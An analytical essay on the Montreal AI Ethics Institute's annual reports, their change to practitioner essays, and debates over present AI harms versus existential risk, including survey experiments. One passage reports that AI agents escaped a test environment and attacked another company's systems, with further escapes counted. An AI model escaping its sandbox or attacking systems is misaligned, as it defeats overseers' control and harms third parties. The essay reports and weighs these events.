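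In their invitation, the editors argue that people may be giving up more for AI's speed and convenience than the bit of effort and few decisions they usually have in mind. They may also be losing the ability to understand how institutions reach decisions, the habit of deliberating, and anyone to hold responsible. The editors expect the loss to go mostly unnoticed. "The risk is ordinariness," they write, meaning that a system can become so useful and familiar that nobody remembers agreeing to its terms.

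Suppose a benefits office has an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions, draft its decisions, and a clerk signs each one. Officially, a human still decides, but if the clerk has three minutes per file, the signature is no longer a review, and nobody at the office may be able to tell an applicant why they were refused. No single step looked alarming, and the office is faster than before. The editors seem to have this kind of case in mind, and it's a more specific worry than the general claim that governance is about power. It is also hard to measure, because people rarely complain about a loss they haven't noticed. The editors asked for essays grounded in evidence and practical experience, which is the right response to that problem.

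The finished report has 91 contributors. AIhub's *State of AI Ethics 2026 report released* (2026), an article on an AI news site, lists its six parts after the introduction:

- participation, sovereignty and practice
- surveillance, warfare and oversight
- labour and infrastructure
- care, classrooms and creative work
- agents, bodies and open models
- literacy, coalitions and government

Surveillance and military AI now share a part of their own, and there are separate chapters on data centres and on agents. MAIEI had covered these subjects before, but less prominently. Volume 7 had an essay on surveillance in public spaces and covered military uses of AI, and the 2021 reports dealt with AI's environmental impact. In the invitation, the editors explained that agents shift the problem from checking what a system produces to deciding who is responsible when it acts.

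The contents also changed from the first plan, which the editors had told contributors was only a starting point. They had proposed an opening chapter called "The Governance Vacuum", a chapter on democracy and disinformation, and another on oil prices and war. The report uses none of these titles, though AIhub mentions disinformation among its subjects. The first chapter after the introduction is instead about participation, including citizens' assemblies.

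Butalid's comment to AIhub is more specific than his 2025 foreword. He asks whether safeguards work in practice, whether anyone is held accountable for an institution's failures, and whether people have any real power to contest its decisions about them. An investigator could answer these questions about a particular hospital or police force much more easily than the question of who has power.

### From digests to essays by practitioners

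The two new reports have little in common with the first six except the name. Gupta's team summarized other people's work, with help from a growing number of guest contributors. The institute thanked ten of them by name in Volume 5. Butalid's team asks people who work with AI, or are affected by it, to write about what they know.

The reports are better for this in some ways. Readers can hear from a voice actor about synthetic voices and from a union about its own bargaining, firsthand accounts that a summary of a paper could not give them. The contents also depend much less on one man's reading. The contributors to Volume 8 include Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador; researchers from the Citizen Lab, which investigates digital surveillance; and members of a film workers' union in British Columbia. The range is still uneven. At least thirty of the 91 contributors work for Canadian organizations,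 and at least fourteen people from outside the institute contributed to both volumes. A small Canadian nonprofit naturally relies on its contacts, so Volume 8 partly reflects MAIEI's own network.

In 2025, Butalid called Volume 7 "a state of AI ethics, from where we sit" and acknowledged that it wasn't the definitive one. This resolves most of the problem with the series' title, which implies a definitive account. A year later, Butalid and Wright called Volume 8 "a comprehensive resource" when introducing their list of contributors. Gupta had also wavered between modest and broad claims for the reports.

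The biggest loss is the research summaries. The early volumes were unsystematic, but readers could learn from them what dozens of papers had found. MAIEI no longer summarizes research this way in its annual report, although the need has grown with the number of papers. A practitioner can explain convincingly why a system failed in one hospital, but readers need studies to know whether it usually fails in hospitals, and they have to find those elsewhere.

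Practitioners also have a stake in what they write about. ACTRA's representatives were describing an agreement that their own union had negotiated, and Silvera runs organizations that campaign for performers' control of their voices and develop technology to protect it. They know the subject as well as anyone and may be right, but they aren't the people to ask whether the protections go too far or don't work. The old summaries could include a second view, because the person who summarized a paper could question it at the end. MAIEI now attaches a standard disclaimer that the essays give their writers' views and that it doesn't guarantee their accuracy, but readers get only the contributor's side. The editors could easily fix much of this by printing a short reply after the more contentious essays, such as one from a film producer after the union's.

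## What the institute says about present harms and existential risk

Under the disclaimer in the two new reports, any argument in them about existential risk is the view of the person who signed it. It seems fair to treat the signed op-eds and columns on the institute's website the same way.

MAIEI seems never to have taken an official position on existential risk. It had two obvious occasions to do so in 2023. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter that asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* (Brauner and Chan, 2023) reported that in May more than a hundred AI professors, along with executives of AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MAIEI's press page lists four items for 2023, and none of their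 titles refers to the letter or the statement. The newsletter may have commented on them at the time.

Others in Montreal took a side sooner. Mila announced in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* that its founder had signed the March letter. IVADO, a research consortium in the city, endorsed the letter in *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) and said that several of its leaders had signed. MAIEI does make official statements on other subjects, and gave one to a Canadian parliamentary committee studying how companies use AI to set prices.

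Unlike MAIEI, AlgorithmWatch (2025), a European nonprofit that also concentrates on present harms, has published its position on long-term AI risk and the reasons for it. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, says the organization takes long-term risks seriously but won't make artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with human-like general ability, its sole focus. Müller and Spielkamp mainly criticize longtermism, which they define as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. They argue that even a 1% chance of extinction, multiplied by an almost endless number of future people, would outweigh any present concern. They object that the 1% is only somebody's opinion, since nobody can estimate it by counting past cases as they would with coin flips, and that the calculation leaves out dignity and rights. Readers have to piece together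 MAIEI's view from what individual writers have said over six years.

### An artificial divide

The earliest of these pieces, and perhaps the best, is the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Research summary* (March 2020), which explains a paper by Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone. The summary has no byline and its author writes as "we", so it comes closer to an institutional view than the later signed articles.

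Prunkl and Whittlestone objected to dividing researchers into near-term and long-term camps because the labels combine several separate questions, including how capable the AI system is, how extreme the harm would be, how certain anyone can be about it, and how long the consequences would last. An issue can be near-term in some of these respects and long-term in others. Police already use facial recognition, and its errors are well known, which makes it a near-term issue. But a government that used it to make itself impossible to remove could affect a country for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting cases like this, which don't fit neatly into either camp.

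The summary's author agreed, called the divide "artificial", and complained that each group oversimplified what the other was doing. The author also said that MAIEI had used similar thinking in its public consultations, including those on the Montreal Declaration, but gave no details.

### Gupta on letters and doomsday stories

In a 2023 interview quoted in TechTarget's *AI existential risk*, Gupta said he found it difficult to sign public letters that were mainly "virtue signaling without any tangible action", and that such letters use up attention without changing anything. The article also attributes to him and like-minded ethicists the view that doomsday stories in the media hinder the levelheaded discussion that good policy needs. That wording is the journalist's, so it's unclear how closely it matches Gupta's own view.

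Gupta also said these letters lacked clarity, which is a little unfair to the March letter, since it specified a minimum length for the pause and named a model as the threshold. Its real weakness was that nobody could make the labs comply, and they carried on. It is harder to say whether the letter had any effect, because a letter can make an idea respectable years before anyone acts on it.

He didn't object to safety work itself. UNIDIR's biography lists him as a technical expert and member at the AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group of outside organizations that worked with the American safety institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). MAIEI's website lists the consortium first among its partners. These ties show a willingness to help with safety standards, but MAIEI doesn't seem to have said what it contributed, and the partnership may be mostly in the past.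 As Huang noted in Volume 7, the Trump administration renamed the safety institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 and gave it new objectives. MAIEI's site still used the old name in late 2026.

### Risks and harms

In March 2025 MAIEI published an op-ed by Charlie Pownall, the founder of AIAAIC, which keeps a public record of AI incidents, and Maki Kanayama, a privacy lawyer who contributes to it. Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, start from two definitions. Risks are negative impacts that "will occur", and harms are damage or loss that has already occurred. Their argument then goes roughly as follows:

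1. Experts mix the two up. A Microsoft list counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, a paper by Stuart Russell and Andrew Critch does the same with security breaches, and a Google DeepMind paper uses the two words interchangeably.
2. Part of the reason is innocent, since laws and academic fields define the words differently.
3. Part of it is self-interest. A company that talks about speculative risks can look responsible without answering for damage it has already done.
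4. Extinction also makes a better headline than biased hiring software, and some researchers like distant risks because they can study them with game theory and control theory.
5. As a result, governments and the public neglect the harms that people are suffering now.

Pownall and Kanayama want laws to separate risks from harms, companies to audit their systems for bias, journalists to be more careful, and independent bodies to monitor harms as they happen. They think research on existential risk can continue as long as it doesn't overshadow more urgent problems.

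Pownall and Kanayama define a risk as something that will occur, which can't be right, because a risk is something that may occur. Suppose a hospital's diagnostic system has a 2% chance of failing badly this year. The hospital has good reason to fix it now, but under this definition there is no risk unless the system is actually going to fail. A danger that somebody prevents would never have been a risk. They probably meant "may occur", since they later write about "speculative risks", which makes no sense if risks are certain.

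Changing "will" to "may" repairs the definition but weakens the argument. The distinction between harm and risk then separates damage already done from damage that might come, which is different from separating everyday problems from extinction. A hiring tool that marked down women last year has done harm, and it also poses a risk to every woman who applies tomorrow. Pownall and Kanayama shift from the first distinction to the second and end up using "risk" as if it meant something distant and doubtful. Prunkl and Whittlestone had warned against bundling distinctions in this way, in a paper MAIEI had recommended five years earlier.

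They are right about the sloppy lists, though. An inadequate fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong, and a regulator who counts it as a harm will overestimate how many people AI has injured. Their claim about companies' motives is plausible, but they don't describe a company that avoided a rule this way. Their recommendations would make sense even if that claim were wrong.

### Ganapini on losing abilities

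Ganapini's essay in the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics* (2025), the web edition of Volume 7, describes a slower kind of damage, a "capability-erosion feedback loop" in which people who use AI lose abilities they need for AI to stay valuable. Ganapini gives three versions of this loop. In the economic one, AI automates jobs without giving workers new ways to develop, so they lose both income and skills. In the cognitive one, students and professionals hand their thinking to AI, get worse at spotting its mistakes, and grow more dependent on it. The psychological one begins with systems that choose what people watch and buy, and that start to write and paint better than people do.

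Only the cognitive version is clearly a loop. For example, a student who lets a chatbot write every essay gets less practice at judging essays, accepts more of the chatbot's errors, and finds it harder to go back to working alone. The psychological version stops after the first step, because Ganapini doesn't say which ability people lose or how losing it would make AI less valuable. The economic version is also missing a step, perhaps that workers without wages can't buy what the automated companies sell.

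Ganapini's appeal to business also depends on AI needing competent people to check it. If the systems become reliable enough, people could lose their skills while AI stays just as profitable, and companies would no longer have the commercial reason for caution that Ganapini gives. People would still be worse off, because they would be less able to notice a serious failure or take over when one happened.

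Ganapini recommends that organizations buy AI that trains its users as they work, evaluate its effect on wellbeing, and choose interfaces that exercise people's judgment instead of replacing it. The essay tries to get past the dispute between people who see AI as an opportunity and people who stress its ethical and social harms, and it doesn't include those who fear losing control of AI on either side. Ganapini doesn't link the recommendations to existential risk, but the link is easy to make, because a population that can't check what AI does would also find it hard to correct a dangerous system.

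The chapter titles that AIhub lists for Volume 8 don't mention existential risk either, nor do they mention alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. An individual essay may well discuss existential risk, perhaps in the chapter on agents or the one called "Oversight built for another era". The newsletter has a similar emphasis. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute described its September and October 2026 issues as covering control over autonomous weapons and AI agents that act for people, among other subjects.

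### Warnings as marketing

The most hostile piece on the subject is *At the Frontier of Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt*, a Tech Futures column from June 2026. Kherroubi Garcia (2026) argues that AI companies call their own products dangerous because fear is an old sales technique. In the 1970s Gene Amdahl, who had left IBM and was making rival computers, accused its sales staff of frightening customers away from his machines. The owners of DR-DOS, a competitor to Microsoft's operating system, later accused Microsoft of similar tactics, and Microsoft paid an estimated $275 million to settle the case.

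According to Kherroubi Garcia, AI companies have adapted the technique by spreading fear of their own products. OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, citing the risk of malicious use. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make its model Claude Mythos Preview generally available, and formed a consortium to prepare the cybersecurity industry for it. On this reading, the companies want people to conclude that only those who built the dangerous products can manage them or write the rules for them.

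This argument has some merit. A company that defines the danger is better placed to shape the regulations, and some critics in TechTarget's article worry that a pause would protect the leading firms. But Kherroubi Garcia goes further and tells readers to see the warnings only as a way to manufacture public trust. IBM cast doubt on other people's machines to sell its own, whereas a company that withholds a model gives up sales, at least for a while. One of the column's examples is the March 2023 letter, which a nonprofit published and whose signatories included Bengio.

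A warning can be true even if the people giving it profit from it. The editor's note says that the Tech Futures series favors rigorous research over industry leaders as a source of information about AI. By that standard, Kherroubi Garcia's column should have addressed what independent testers found when they examined Mythos, but it doesn't.

The following month, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Millar, 2026, *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*). The attack came nowhere near causing extinction, but loss of control is no longer only a forecast. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) counted three major escapes by early September, but objected that the word "rogue" makes software sound human and hides the real issues. Millar, a Canadian AI ethicist,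 finds the companies' statements full of contradictions and still treats the danger as real, as Kherroubi Garcia could have done.

### The case for acting early

People usually learn to control a technology by studying what goes wrong, as when investigators examine a plane crash to make later planes safer. This can't work for extinction, because nobody would be left to investigate. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper that answers a *Nature* editorial against talk of "AI doomsday", takes its title from the principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

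This argument can count only people alive today, without the endless future generations that Müller and Spielkamp complain about. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that AI kills everyone within twenty years. With eight billion people alive, the expected toll is eight million deaths. The probability is made up, and their point that such probabilities are opinions still stands, but nobody can be sure that the true figure is lower. Müller and Spielkamp have no better data for the route to collapse they suggest, which runs from human rights violations through the erosion of democracy to a failure to deal with threats together.

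Work on present harms and work on existential risk can also overlap. Brauner and Chan argued in *Time* that people should discuss both, and the magazine summarized their case by saying that fixing current problems could help prevent extinction threats. Outside audits, mandatory incident reporting and liability for damage give regulators some power over companies, whether the worry is bias or loss of control. The oversight bodies that Pownall and Kanayama propose could address both concerns. Brian Green, a technology ethicist at Santa Clara University, told TechTarget that big problems are easier to solve for people who have already worked on smaller ones.

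The overlap is only partial. Testing whether an agent can escape its sandbox doesn't help a woman whom a hiring tool has rejected, and the two problems need different specialists. Müller and Spielkamp accept that each side could in theory learn from the other, but say this fails when longtermists rank extinction above everything else. That is a fair criticism of anyone who holds that ranking, but someone can worry about extinction without holding it.

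### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Gupta thought doomsday stories crowd out better discussions, and Pownall and Kanayama thought they push present harms aside. The same claim appears in academic work, including the peer-reviewed paper *AI and the falling sky*. The claim is partly empirical, and two political scientists at the University of Zurich have tested it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential risks from AI. Other groups read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style consistent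 across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

If talk of extinction distracts people, the first group should have rated immediate harms lower. The table shows the effect of the existential headlines on those ratings. The adjusted P value is roughly the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses the study tested. Researchers usually want it below 0.05.

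| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

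Only one of the seven results suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from immediate harms. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and didn't recur in the third and largest experiment. The one clear result was in the opposite direction, with people in the first experiment who had read about extinction rating AI as more capable of immediate harm. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but participants still rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

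Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that a few frightening headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs, but they can't show whether years of such headlines would. The participants were members of the public on a survey website, who can easily worry about two things at once. Parliamentary committees and foundations have limited time and money, so what they give to one issue isn't available for the other. Most of the serious versions of the complaint are about funding and regulation, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't study.

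There is little evidence that concern about existential risk draws money and political attention away from present harms. Müller and Spielkamp point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, gave $336 million to AI safety research. This shows that the subject attracts money, but Open Philanthropy might otherwise have spent it on malaria nets or pandemic preparedness rather than on work against discrimination. They also report that a fellowship from the same funder placed someone in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI policy. That is better evidence of influence, but they don't identify a measure against present harms that the Senate dropped as a result.

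Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that campaigns built on existential risk had not produced lasting public engagement, and that concern rose when messages dealt with jobs, relationships and mental health. If they are right, even people who mainly fear extinction have a reason to want organizations like MAIEI to keep writing about present harms.
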